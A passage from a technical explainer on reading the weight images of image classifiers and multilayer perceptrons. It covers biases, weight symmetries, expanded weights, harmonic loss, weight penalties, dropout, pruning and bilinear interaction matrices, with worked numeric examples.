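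A useful unit may also resemble no digit. MNIST digits are centred by mass, so the heavy top bar of a 7 puts its foot lower than that of a 1. A unit with positive weights near the bottom edge can separate the two digits, and its image would be a faint bar where most digits have no ink.

### The bias decides when the unit is active

A unit with weights w and bias b has a positive output only when w · x + b is above zero. The weight image doesn't show b, so two units with identical images can behave quite differently. The table shows the output of a unit with weights (1, 1) on two pixels for three biases.

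| Input | b = 0 | b = −1.5 | b = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a bias of 0, ink in either pixel activates the unit. With a bias of −1.5, only ink in both pixels activates it, and with −3 the unit is never active, however clear its weight image is.

The weights and bias are enough to show that some units are always inactive or always active. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest possible value of w · x + b is the sum of the positive weights plus the bias. If this is zero or less, the ReLU always outputs zero and the unit has no effect. The smallest possible value is the sum of the negative weights plus the bias. If this is above zero, the ReLU never changes the value and the unit is linear. Most units lie between these extremes. To find how often they are active, a programmer has to run the network on real images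 and count, and could then print the percentage above each weight image.

### Neither order nor contrast means anything alone

The ten templates of a linear classifier come in a fixed order, from 0 to 9, but hidden units have no such order. *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry* (Jacobson, 2024) uses coloured squares for the weights to show that a network computes exactly the same result if you reorder the rows and columns of a matrix and make the matching changes to its inputs and outputs. The 40 units in the scikit-learn example could appear in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders. Adjacent weight images in a figure are therefore no more closely related than any other two. The first 16 units are also as fair a sample as any other 16, provided nobody has sorted them.

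Contrast is almost as arbitrary, because of a property of the ReLU. For any c > 0,

ReLU(c z) = c ReLU(z)

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves every score unchanged. Suppose a unit has incoming weights (0.2, −0.1), a bias of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 3. On the input (1, 0), it outputs 0.25 and adds 0.75 to the score. With c = 10, the incoming weights become (2, −1), the bias 0.5 and the outgoing weight 0.3. The unit now outputs 2.5 but still adds 0.75. If both versions were drawn on the same brightness scale, the first would look nearly flat grey and the second would have strong contrast.

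Multiplying each weight image by the length of the unit's outgoing weight vector removes the ambiguity, because the factors c and 1/c cancel. Subtracting the average of the ten outgoing weights first makes sense. Displaying the images on a common scale then gives strong contrast to units with large weights both from the pixels and to the scores.

Weight decay eventually determines c. If the penalty excludes biases, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. The scikit-learn network stops training long before its weak penalty could make them equal.

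### Units that work together

Even someone who knows a unit's bias and outgoing weights can misread its image, because training adjusts all the units at once, and one unit can produce errors that others correct. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) call this co-adaptation in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They compared 100 first-layer weight images from an ordinary MNIST network with 100 from a network trained with a random half of its hidden units switched off for each training image, so that no unit could rely on particular others. The ordinary network's images were hard to interpret, while the other network's looked like strokes. They took this as confirmation of their explanation. Although they judged the images only by eye, the comparison is at least good evidence that the difficulty comes partly from the training and not only from the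 digits.

Networks with similar accuracy can have very different weight images. In *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, Krotov and Hopfield (2018) trained two MNIST networks, each with 2,000 hidden units. They trained the first in the usual way. For the second, they found the first-layer weights with a rule that never used the labels, then froze them and trained only the output layer. Both networks had a test error of about 1.5 per cent. The second network's weight images contained slanted lines, corners and digit-like shapes, with weights of zero around the edge. The first network had large weights even near the edge, on pixels that contain ink in only a few training images.

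The more readable network didn't assign one unit to each digit either. One of its units raised the score for 7 and lowered the score for 0, and another responded to both 2 and 4. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's weight images looked speckled, while those from the unlabelled rule had smooth areas of colour. The ordinary network had the lower test error, at 44.7 per cent against 49.3.

Four pixels are enough to show how a clear pattern can be present in two units and visible in neither. Let

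t = (1, 1, 0, 0)

n = (3, −3, 3, −3)

In a grid of 2 by 2 pixels, t is a bright bar across the top and n is a pair of stripes. Suppose one hidden unit has the weights t + n and another has t − n:

t + n = (4, −2, 3, −3)

t − n = (−2, 4, −3, 3)

Both images look irregular, and neither shows a bar. If both biases are zero and both outgoing weights to some class are 1, the class score is the sum of the two outputs. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), each weighted sum is 2, so the score is 4. The irregular parts cancel in the sum, so the score equals 2t · x, the score from a single clean bar template with weights (2, 2, 0, 0).

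On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the weighted sums are 4 and −2. The ReLU turns the −2 into zero, so it no longer cancels part of the 4, and the score is 4 instead of 2t · x = 2. The table shows two more inputs.

| Input | Output of t + n | Output of t − n | Score | 2t · x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

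The pair acts as a bar detector when both units are active, which happens when t · x is larger than |n · x|. The full bar and the fully inked square meet this condition because their left and right pixels are equal, so n · x is zero. A single speck of ink doesn't meet it, and even a speck outside the bar gives a score of 3. The irregular part n has no effect on the network's response to the first two inputs but dominates its response to a speck.

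Something similar may explain a 3Blue1Brown demonstration in which the trained digit network confidently classifies an image of random noise as a 5. The lesson's own explanation is that the network was trained only on neat, centred digits, so nothing in its training pushed it towards uncertain outputs.

### Expanded weights

In the example with the bar, adding the two weight vectors recovers the pattern: (t + n) + (t − n) = 2t. The same calculation works for a whole network. Multiplying the two weight matrices gives the *expanded weights*

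W2 W1

with one row per class and one column per pixel. For the scikit-learn network this is a 10 × 784 matrix, which a programmer can draw as ten images with the digits as labels. Row k is the sum of all 40 weight images, each multiplied by its outgoing weight to class k. The order of the units no longer matters, and the factors c and 1/c cancel.

Expanded weights treat every ReLU as if it let everything through. The exact weights depend on the image. If D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is active on image x and a 0 for each silent one, then

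s = W2 D(x) (W1 x + b1) + b2

On image x, the network therefore gives the same scores as a linear classifier with weights W2 D(x) W1. In the example, these weights are 2t for the image (1, 1, 0, 0). For (1, 0, 0, 0), only the first unit is active, so the weights are (4, −2, 3, −3), and slightly brightening the first pixel raises the score at a rate of 4 instead of 2. A network with 40 units has up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of active and silent units, about a trillion, though real digits produce only a small fraction of them. The expanded weights W2 W1 apply only when all 40 units are active, which may never happen for any digit.

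The most serious errors occur when units with opposite patterns both support the same class. Suppose one unit has the weights (1, −1), another has (−1, 1), and both have an outgoing weight of 1. Their joint contribution is

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|

The score rises whenever the two pixels differ, regardless of which is brighter. The expanded weights are (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), so the image is blank even though the score depends on both pixels.

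*Visualizing Weights* describes a real case from InceptionV1, a convolutional network for photographs. Some of its units respond to fine texture on one side and smoothness on the other. Units in a later layer, called boundary detectors, combine both orientations, so they respond to a change of texture in either direction. A unit that responds to fine texture two layers before a boundary detector may strongly influence it, raising its output in some photographs and lowering it in others. In the expanded weights, these influences cancel, so the two units seem unconnected.

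The method can also make complicated connections easier to understand. Another InceptionV1 unit gets its largest weights from several units that distinguish black and white from colour. Multiplying through one more layer shows that their combined effect is to detect a lack of colour in the centre. *Visualizing Weights* computes such products as gradients, after replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one. To find the cases where this approximation misleads, it suggests looking at the gradient for a particular image, or searching for the largest gradient that any image can produce between the two units. Another way to deal with the problem is to build the network from bilinear layers, which use products of weighted sums in place of the ReLU.

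In a digit classifier, expanded weights also have the same limits as a single template per class. A hidden layer is useful partly because different combinations of units can produce a high score for different kinds of 0, as ml4a explains. Adding the units into one image of a 0 blends those kinds together, much as the linear classifier blended left-facing and right-facing horses.

### Why deeper matrices have no image of their own

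In 3Blue1Brown's network, 12,544 of the 13,002 parameters are weights that connect pixels to the first hidden layer. The matrix between the two hidden layers has only 256 weights, and its columns correspond to hidden units instead of pixels, so its rows can't be displayed directly as digit images. Multiplying a row by the first matrix gives a 28 × 28 image, but the result is again a set of expanded weights that leaves out the ReLUs.

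*Visualizing Weights* names missing context as one of three barriers to reading the weights of hidden layers. A reader can't interpret a weight of 0.8 from unit 7 to unit 12 without knowing what activates unit 7 and what unit 12 does. The article compares this to reading a compiled program, where the reader must first name the values in the processor's registers. Even in the first hidden layer, where every input is a pixel with a known place and colour, the reader doesn't know what a unit's output is for.

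The first hidden layer is also harder to read because the important relation may be between units that no single matrix connects, as in the boundary detectors. The cancelling pair t + n and t − n is a small example of this problem, since the bar appears only when the next layer adds the two units' outputs.

The third reason is the number of weights. Krotov and Hopfield's MNIST networks each had 1,568,000 weights in the first layer, and the published figure shows 20 of the 2,000 units, or 1 per cent. When there are many weights, people often look only at the largest. *Visualizing Weights* warns that there is usually a long tail of small weights, and that nobody knows how much of a network's behaviour depends on them. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on the inner workings of language models, says that some weights between learned features are "interference weights", which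 are real connections in the model but are essentially noise. Looking for their purpose would be futile, because they don't reduce the loss and may even increase it.

### A network whose first layer is readable

Some perceptrons do have readable first-layer images. In *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2*, Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012) trained networks to remove artificial noise from small patches of photographs. The simplest took a noisy patch of 17 by 17 pixels, passed it through one layer of 2,047 hidden units and produced a cleaned patch of the same size. Most of the first-layer weight images either resembled Gabor filters, which are short sets of parallel stripes that fade out at the edges, or were concentrated in a single dot.

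A third, smaller group looked noisy because each image was scaled separately, which stretched tiny differences between nearly equal weights to full contrast. These units came last when Burger and colleagues sorted the units by the standard deviation of their weights. The average weight differed from one such unit to the next, so the researchers interpreted them as detectors of a patch's overall brightness.

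The output of this network is also an image, so each unit's outgoing weights form a 17 × 17 patch too. Apart from a scaling factor, the outgoing patch looked much like the incoming one. Together they show that the unit detects a striped pattern in the noisy patch and adds the same pattern to the clean one. In a digit classifier, each unit's outgoing weights are just ten numbers. The training task may also matter. Each noisy patch came with 289 correct output values instead of a single label, and the researchers could add fresh noise at every training step, so the network never saw the same patch twice.

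These networks use the tanh function, which levels off at −1 and 1, instead of the ReLU, and this changes which features of the picture are arbitrary. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its weights, both incoming and outgoing, doesn't change the network's output, so a light stripe on a dark ground and a dark stripe on a light one can belong to equivalent units. The overall size of the weights does matter, because large weights push the unit's output towards −1 or 1. Burger and colleagues found that this levelling off helps the network remove noise.

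Clear patterns became rarer in deeper networks. With two hidden layers, many first-layer weight images looked noisy or were hard to interpret, and with four they looked noisier still, although the denoising improved each time. The outgoing weights of the last hidden layer still looked like clean stripes and dots. When the researchers switched on one first-layer unit and set the others to zero, the output often resembled that unit's weight image. They called this result tentative because the later layers had never received a single feature by itself during training.

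### Checking an interpretation

Someone who sees a small arc in a hidden unit's weight image might believe the unit detects the top of a 9. The simplest check is to subtract the unit's saved starting weights from its final weights, as with a template. Training never reorders the units within a run, so each final image can be matched exactly to its starting image. If the arc is absent from the difference, it was there by chance from the start. If the difference is blank, the unit was probably never active, and any pattern in its image is accidental.

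The same comparison is possible for a whole layer. *Biologically plausible deep learning* (2019) compares networks trained in the usual way with networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) uses a three-layer perceptron with a frozen first layer as a baseline, and the baseline's loss falls more slowly than with ordinary training. If freezing the first layer at random values hardly lowers a network's accuracy, the later layers can do well with random patterns, and we should be less confident that the learned patterns explain how the network works.

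A programmer could test whether the network depends on the supposed 9 detector by replacing the unit's output with its average over the training images and checking whether the network then makes more mistakes on 9s than on other digits. Setting the output to zero is simpler but can mislead. If a unit always outputs about 5, zeroing it shifts each score by a nearly constant amount, much like changing the biases, and the resulting errors would have little to do with the pattern in the unit's image.

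Joint coding complicates this test. In the example with the bar, removing t − n halves the score for (1, 1, 0, 0) but doesn't affect the score for (1, 0, 0, 0), where the unit's output was already zero. If two units do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even if the job is important. Burger and colleagues reduced this problem by removing many units at once. They repeatedly chose 1,500 of the 3,072 first-layer units in their best denoising network, and in each of the other units they replaced every weight with that unit's average weight. They scored each chosen unit by the network's average performance on 11 test photographs, then averaged the unit's scores over many rounds. The units with the best scores tended to have clearer, larger-scale patterns, and those with the worst looked noisier. Noisy-looking units were therefore less useful on average in that network, even though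 networks with more of them performed better.

The most demanding check is to train the network again from a different random start. The units will come out in a different order, so the programmer first has to match them, for instance by pairing units whose outputs on the same test images correlate most strongly. If an arc appears in a matching unit in most runs, the data and the training procedure probably favour it. Igarashi and colleagues did something close to this when they trained on five overlapping selections of their photographs. They got similar weight images each time and published the clearest.

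Two runs can have the same expanded weights even when their single units do not match. For example, a second run of the four-pixel network might produce the units t + m and t − m, where m is a different irregular pattern. No unit in one run would then have a counterpart in the other, but the expanded weights would be 2t in both. This is a reason to compare the expanded weights between runs as well as the single units, at least on images where most of the relevant units are active.

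## How training choices change the weight images

Noisy weight images alone don't establish that training went wrong, because researchers have produced both noisy and clear images from equally accurate classifiers. Teaching material often treats the noise as a symptom of poor training, and the usual remedies are longer training, a lower learning rate or a stronger weight penalty. There is a real mechanism by which each could reduce the noise.

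### Noise as a symptom

According to scikit-learn, longer training would make the weight images in its perceptron example much smoother. Part of this comes from the display, where the random starting weights look fainter as the colour range widens to fit larger learned weights. If the starting weights go up to 0.08 and the largest learned weight grows from 0.4 to 0.8, the starting noise drops from 20 to 10 per cent of a zero-centred range. Training also gradually overrides the noise at pixels whose values vary between images.

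Longer training barely reduces the graininess at the border, because only the weight penalty changes the weights there. With the example's penalty and learning rate and the library's default batch size and momentum, halving the border noise would take about 6,600 passes through the training images, and the example makes eight.

In a linear classifier that starts from zero, longer training makes the weight images less smooth. The first step gives each template the class average minus the overall average, which is blurry. Fine detail appears later because gradient descent learns slowly along patterns in which the training images vary little. The table compares the weight on the alternating light and dark pattern with the weight on uniform brightening, for the long row of correlated pixels from the discussion of distractors. It assumes a squared-error loss, a learning rate of 0.01, and classes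 that differ equally along both patterns.

| Training steps | Alternating pattern relative to uniform pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 148 |
| 10,000 | 359 |

The smoothest template may belong to a classifier that has barely started to learn, so a plot of the loss on held-out images is a better guide than smoothness to whether training was too short.

Every training step adds multiples of the current batch's images to the weights, so at a high learning rate the last few batches leave visible grain in the weight images. A programmer can check for this by averaging the weights over the last few hundred steps, or by finishing training at a much lower rate. If the grain disappears, the learning rate was probably the cause. One oversized step can also push a hidden unit's weighted sum below zero for every training image. The unit then receives no more updates from the data,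 and its image keeps whatever pattern it had at that moment.

Noisy weight images don't reliably indicate a poor network. Krotov and Hopfield's ordinary MNIST network was as accurate as their network with more readable weights, and Burger and colleagues' deeper denoising networks performed better than shallower ones, even though their weights looked noisier.

### The harmonic-loss experiment

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, trained two classifiers on MNIST, each with a single 784 × 10 weight matrix. Both used batches of 64 images, a learning rate of 0.001 and ten passes through the training set. One used cross-entropy loss and reached a test accuracy of 92.50 per cent. The other used a new loss, called harmonic loss, and reached 92.49 per cent, a difference of one image in the test set of 10,000. Yet the cross-entropy weight images looked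 noisy, while the harmonic ones looked like handwritten digits on a nearly empty background.

The harmonic classifier replaces the dot product with the distance between the image and each template:

d_k = ‖x − w_k‖

It turns the distances into probabilities without using exponentials:

p_k = d_k^(−n) / (d_1^(−n) + … + d_C^(−n))

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The exponent n sets how sharply the probabilities respond to distance. If two classes are at distances of 6 and 7.5, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.56 when n is 1 and 0.998 when n is 28.

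Differentiating the loss gives the training step for one image:

change in w_k = η n (y_k − p_k) (x − w_k) / d_k²

A cross-entropy step adds a multiple of the image to the correct template, whereas a harmonic step moves that template *towards* the image and the other templates away from it. For example, a border pixel that is empty in every image might start with a weight of 0.03. Cross-entropy never changes this weight. In the harmonic step, x − w_k is −0.03 at this pixel, so every image of class k moves the weight towards zero.

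### How close the weights are to class centres

When harmonic training has converged, the steps for all the images cancel, which gives

w_k = Σ_i a_ik x_i / Σ_i a_ik

where a_ik = (y_ik − p_ik) / d_ik². Images of class k have positive coefficients and all other images have negative ones. If the negative ones are small enough to ignore, the template is a weighted average of its own class's images, and an average of centred handwritten digits looks like a digit.

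Baek and colleagues state this as a theorem, but their proof assumes that the pushes from other classes roughly balance out. They add that the contribution of other classes is negligible in many practical settings. On MNIST it can't be entirely negligible, because assigning each test digit to the nearest class average gets only about 82 per cent right, ten points less than the harmonic classifier. So the learned templates must differ from plain averages in ways that change the classification of many digits, even if a viewer can hardly see the differences.

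A calculation for one pixel shows how the difference arises. Suppose two images of class k have values of 0.8 and 0.6 at that pixel and coefficients of 1, and an image of another class has a value of 0.5 and a coefficient of −0.2. The negative coefficient moves the weight away from the other class's value, from the class k average of 0.70 to (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.1) / 1.8 = 0.72.

The exponent n also affects the result. In a deep network, training can move the hidden values towards the templates until the distances are nearly zero. This can't happen when the inputs are pixels, because they are fixed and one template can't equal thousands of different images. If n is low, the classifier can become more confident only by increasing the ratio between the distances, which may push the templates well beyond the class averages. Baek and colleagues used an exponent of 1 for their small algorithmic tasks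 and 28 for a language model, but they don't state the exponent in their description of the MNIST experiment.

The harmonic classifier still has linear decision boundaries, because choosing the nearest template is the same as choosing the largest w_k · x − ½‖w_k‖², as with the class averages earlier. Both classifiers therefore separate the digits with the same kind of boundary, so it is unsurprising that they are equally accurate.

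Baek and colleagues present a toy problem that harmonic loss solves and cross-entropy doesn't. It has five points, each in its own class, with one at (0, 0) and the other four around it. But they define the cross-entropy scores without biases, so every class scores 0 at the central point. An ordinary linear classifier with biases can solve the problem. If the outer points are at distance 1, for example, each point can be its own class's weight vector, with a bias of −½ for the four outer classes and 0 for the central one.

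### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

The MNIST account doesn't describe the starting weights, the optimiser or any weight decay, all of which affect the background. Baek and colleagues attribute the noisy background to cross-entropy, which gives no incentive to reduce irrelevant weights to zero. This is true of the loss alone, but strong enough weight decay supplies that incentive. Ten passes through the training data in batches of 64 take about 9,400 steps. With AdamW, the optimiser in their algorithmic experiments, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. A decay of 0.01, which they used in those experiments, would leave 91 per cent of a border weight's starting value, while a decay of 0.5 would leave about 1 per cent.

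Starting both classifiers with zero weights would be a simpler control. Linear classifiers don't need random starting weights, and with a zero start the border of the cross-entropy templates would be exactly zero. Any remaining difference would come from the pixels that contain ink.

The display may also exaggerate the contrast. The published figure colours weights below 0.01 yellow. Harmonic templates are on the same scale as the pixels, but the scale of cross-entropy templates depends on the penalty and the length of training, so a weight of 0.01 may not be equally small in both.

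Each harmonic template also contains something close to the average of all digits, which nothing in cross-entropy training would add to its templates. A fairer comparison would subtract each set's average template from the ten templates in that set. This would not change any classification, provided the harmonic scores are first written in linear form with their biases kept. But it would give the harmonic template for 0 a negative centre, making it look less like a written zero.

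Harmonic loss also changes both how classes are scored, by using distances, and how those distances become probabilities. Baek and colleagues tested the two changes separately only on algorithmic tasks. Either change alone was enough for a task about points on a lattice, but modular addition needed both. On raw pixels, let d_k be the distance between the image x and the weights w_k. Applying an ordinary softmax to the scores −½d_k² gives a linear classifier whose bias must equal −½‖w_k‖², because the ‖x‖² term is the same for every class and cancels.

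The restriction on the bias turns out to be harmless. Adding a common image a to all ten templates changes no softmax probability, and a programmer can choose a so that the biases fit:

w_k · a = c − b_k − ½‖w_k‖²

Here c is any constant. There are ten equations and 784 unknown pixel values, so a solution exists unless the templates happen to be redundant. The fully trained distance-based classifier would therefore have the same differences between templates as the ordinary one wherever the data determine them, with the same fine grain, so measuring squared distance isn't enough to remove the noise.

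The experiment compares two trained classifiers by eye. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability is hard to measure when nobody knows what the correct picture is. The result is still good evidence that a classifier with a noisy template can be accurate, because one example is enough to show this. It is much weaker evidence that the loss, rather than the handling of starting weights, made the images clear.

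### What followed in 2026

Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, controlled the training more carefully. They replaced only the last layer of each network and kept the same method of choosing starting weights, optimiser, batch size, stopping rule and random seeds. On images, they tested four kinds of network, including a perceptron with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three harder datasets.

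Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, gave the most reliable accuracy. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance, which the original harmonic loss uses, was a solid baseline, and cross-entropy was a strong one on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the five datasets.

Miller-Golub and colleagues also correct Baek and colleagues' claim that harmonic loss is scale-invariant. With ordinary distance, this holds only if the images and the templates are rescaled together. Making one digit brighter changes the ratios between its distances to the templates. This sensitivity helps the weight images, because it forces the templates to have roughly the brightness of real digits.

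The follow-up doesn't show whether harmonic loss makes weight images clearer. In its networks, the distance layer comes after the hidden layers, so that layer's templates are lists of hidden values with no pixel positions. The researchers measured interpretability by how much of the variation in hidden values lies along a few directions. A network whose hidden values all fell on one line would score perfectly, even if no one could read its first-layer weights.

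The choice of distance suggests further experiments on pixels. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences, is related to class medians instead of averages. If 40 per cent of the images in a class have full ink at some pixel and the rest have none, the average there is 0.4 and the median is 0. A template of medians would show a digit with thin, hard-edged strokes, even though the classifier had seen the same images.

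### Squared and absolute-value penalties

Strengthening the weight penalty makes the weight images smoother. For a least-squares classifier, a squared penalty has the same effect as adding a constant c to the variance of the training images along every direction. This limits the amplification of low-variance patterns, the source of most of the fine grain in the weight images. In the row of correlated pixels, setting c = 1 reduces the amplification of the alternating pattern relative to the uniform one from 361 to 19.

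The smoothing can remove useful corrections as well as noise. The two-pixel Gaussian example, in which the second pixel only cancels a distractor, shows the cost:

| Constant c | Weights, rescaled | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | (1, 1.2) | 1.8% |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 5.4% |
| very large | (1, 0) | 6.9% |

The last row has the clearest image, because only the pixel that differs between the classes has any weight, but that row also has the most errors. The example assumes that the covariance is known exactly, so the penalty can only reduce accuracy. With a limited training set, some of the fine detail in the weights is sampling error, and a moderate penalty usually improves accuracy. The best penalty strength is the one that works best on held-out images, which may not produce the most attractive picture.

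An absolute-value penalty produces images in which many weights are exactly zero. It adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, so its slope for any nonzero weight is λ or −λ, however small the weight. A weight stays at zero unless the slope of the original loss at zero is larger than λ in size. The weights for empty border pixels therefore end at zero, as do those for many pixels inside the digits.

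The two penalties also treat similar pixels differently. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value and the classifier needs weights that sum to 1. The squared penalty is 0.5λ for the weights (0.5, 0.5) and λ for (1, 0), so it spreads the weight over both pixels. The absolute-value penalty is λ in both cases, but if one pixel is even slightly more useful than the other, it tends to keep that pixel and drop its neighbour.

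In scikit-learn's L1 example, a white pixel may carry as much information about the digit as the coloured one beside it. The example's clean background also comes with accuracy well below what a linear classifier with a squared penalty can reach on MNIST, according to the example's description.

### Dropout and adversarial training

Hinton and colleagues got first-layer images that looked like strokes when they switched off random hidden units during training, a method now usually called dropout. The bar detector from the previous section shows how this can happen, because its units t + n and t − n cancel each other's irregular part n only when both are on.

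On the input (1, 0.8, 0, 0), the two units output 2.4 and 1.2, so the score is 3.6. Suppose training switches off each unit half the time and doubles the output of any unit left on, which keeps the average score the same. With only the first unit on, the score is 4.8, and with only the second it is 2.4. If both units had the clean weights t, each would output 1.8 before doubling, so either one alone would give 3.6. A unit that is switched off can't cancel the error from the other unit's irregular part, so removing that part can reduce the training error.

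Dropout can also apply to the pixels themselves. With a squared-error loss and half the pixels switched off, the expected extra loss is

Σ_j w_j² × average of x_j²

This resembles weight decay with a separate strength for each pixel. The penalty is strongest where ink is common and zero where ink never appears, so it would leave the random starting weights in the border of an MNIST image unchanged.

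Adversarial training affects the border weights too. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can lower a two-class linear classifier's score for the correct answer by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum includes the border weights, because the attacker can change border pixels that are normally blank. Training on the altered images therefore shrinks weights that ordinary training would leave unchanged. The effect is similar to a penalty on the weights' absolute values, except that it weakens for images the classifier already gets right by a wide margin.

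In the Gaussian example, suppose an attacker can shift both measurements by 0.5. The error rate of the classifier with weights (1, 2) then rises from 1.0 to 50 per cent, because the attack exactly cancels the average difference between the classes. The error rate of the classifier with weights (1, 0) rises from 6.9 to 16 per cent. Dropping the weight on the distractor makes the image clearer and the classifier more robust, but it also makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered data.

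Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a similar change in real networks when they compared the first-layer weights of MNIST networks trained with and without adversarially altered images. Adversarial training made the weights more localised and easier to interpret. They judged this by eye, as in the dropout comparison, but it does agree with the mathematical prediction that weights with little benefit should shrink.

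### Pruning and local features

Pruning removes weights, whereas the methods so far change the loss or the training images. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) pruned a perceptron with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, which they trained on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The photographs were 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as in CIFAR-10.

After each round of training, the researchers deleted the smallest 30 per cent of the remaining weights in each hidden layer. They then reset the other weights to their values from early in the first round (step 1,000) and trained again. After about 13 rounds, 1 per cent of the weights remain, and each first-layer unit has an average of 31 of its original 3,072.

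Accuracy rose from under 9 per cent to over 12 per cent. Both figures are low, but well above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Pixels still connected to the same first-layer unit tended to lie close together, and the 30 units with the most connections had surviving weights in small patches or along short lines. Some had positive and negative weights side by side, like the edge detectors in convolutional networks. Units with about 20 surviving connections showed no such structure.

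Accuracy fell much faster when Pellegrini and Biroli removed the most connected units, which had the clear patterns, than when they removed the least connected ones. This is stronger evidence than a picture alone that the units with clear patterns matter, but it doesn't separate the effect of a clear pattern from the effect of having more weights.

They also varied the data and the task. With smaller training sets, the benefit of pruning shrank and eventually vanished, and the surviving connections became as scattered as if weights had been deleted at random. Their explanation is that with few images, accidental fluctuations in the weights become as large as the useful weights, so deleting the smallest weights no longer separates the two. Even 5 per cent of their data is more than all of CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 may have too few images for a perceptron to develop local features this way.

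The other test merged the 1,000 classes into ten groups in two ways. When the classes in each group shared a meaning, such as dogs or devices, the network reached 36 per cent accuracy, and pruning left local features. When the groups were arbitrary, it reached at most 13 per cent, and pruning left no local features. Both versions used the same photographs, so local features depend on the task as well as the images. To form them, the network needs a task it can learn by more than memorising.

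*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that fully connected networks learned local features without pruning or a special penalty. The networks were trained on an artificial classification task whose inputs had local structure that averages and covariances can't describe. Without such structure, little in the data favours a local filter. If the covariance between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, the directions of variation are waves that stretch across the whole image, so the covariance doesn't single out any small patch. An edge, by contrast, makes many neighbouring pixels change together in a particular place.

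Photographs are full of edges, but the weight images of Krotov and Hopfield's ordinary CIFAR-10 network were still speckled, so the right structure in the data is evidently not enough to prevent speckle. The pruning experiments suggest that the number of images also matters, and a penalty may partly make up for having too few. Pellegrini and Biroli cite 2020 work by Neyshabur in which a modified absolute-value penalty produced local weights from a small dataset with many altered copies of each image.

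### What a clear image proves

Clearer weight images do not reliably indicate higher or lower accuracy. Compared with ordinary classifiers, those with clearer images were equally accurate in the harmonic-loss experiment, more accurate after pruning, and less accurate on CIFAR-10 when they used Krotov and Hopfield's unsupervised learning rule.

The clarity of the weight images is more strongly linked with robustness, but mainly in one direction. Adversarial training makes the images clearer by removing weights that an attacker could exploit. Images can also become clearer without the classifier becoming more robust. For instance, adding the same picture of an 8 to all ten templates of a softmax classifier leaves it exactly as easy to fool as before.

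Even a perfect picture of the class can give the wrong idea of how the classifier decides. Among the distances that Miller-Golub and colleagues tested is Mahalanobis distance, which takes the covariance of the inputs into account:

d_k² = (x − w_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − w_k)

In the Gaussian example, the templates can then be the exact class averages, (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so both images are blank at the second pixel. But choosing the nearer template uses the pixel weights Σ⁻¹(3, 0), which are proportional to (1, 2), so the decision still depends twice as strongly on the second pixel as on the first. The cancelling weights are now in Σ⁻¹, which the template images don't show.

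## Clearer images computed from the same weights

Combining weights before drawing them can reveal effects that separate weight images don't show. Expanded weights combine the weights of an ordinary multilayer perceptron this way, but they leave out its ReLUs. A similar combination is exact if the hidden units multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU.

### Hidden units that multiply

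A unit of this kind has two weight vectors, w_i and v_i, and outputs the product

h_i = (w_i · x)(v_i · x)

A layer of such units is a *bilinear layer*. If u_i is the unit's outgoing weight to one class and there are no biases, the score of that class is

s = Σ_i u_i (w_i · x)(v_i · x)

Multiplying out one product gives a term w_ij v_ik x_j x_k for every pair of pixels j and k. Each pair of different pixels appears twice, once in each order, and only the sum of its two coefficients affects the score. Splitting that sum evenly between the two orders gives a symmetric matrix B:

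B = ½ Σ_i u_i (w_i v_iᵀ + v_i w_iᵀ)

s = xᵀ B x

Here w_i v_iᵀ is the matrix with w_ij v_ik in row j and column k. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls B an interaction matrix because each entry shows how strongly the score depends on a pair of pixels. For MNIST, B has 307,720 distinct entries per class, too many to inspect one by one.

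Its eigenvectors are easier to view. A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors q_1, q_2 and so on, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2 and so on. In terms of these, the score is

s = λ_1 (q_1 · x)² + λ_2 (q_2 · x)² + …

Each eigenvector has one entry per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image. An input that matches an eigenvector gets a higher score if the eigenvalue is positive and a lower score if it is negative. All the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues reproduce every score exactly.

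Take one hidden unit with w = (1, 1), v = (1, −1) and u = 1. Its weight images are a uniform patch and a contrast between two pixels. The matrices are

w vᵀ = [1, −1; 1, −1]

v wᵀ = [1, 1; −1, −1]

B = [1, 0; 0, −1]

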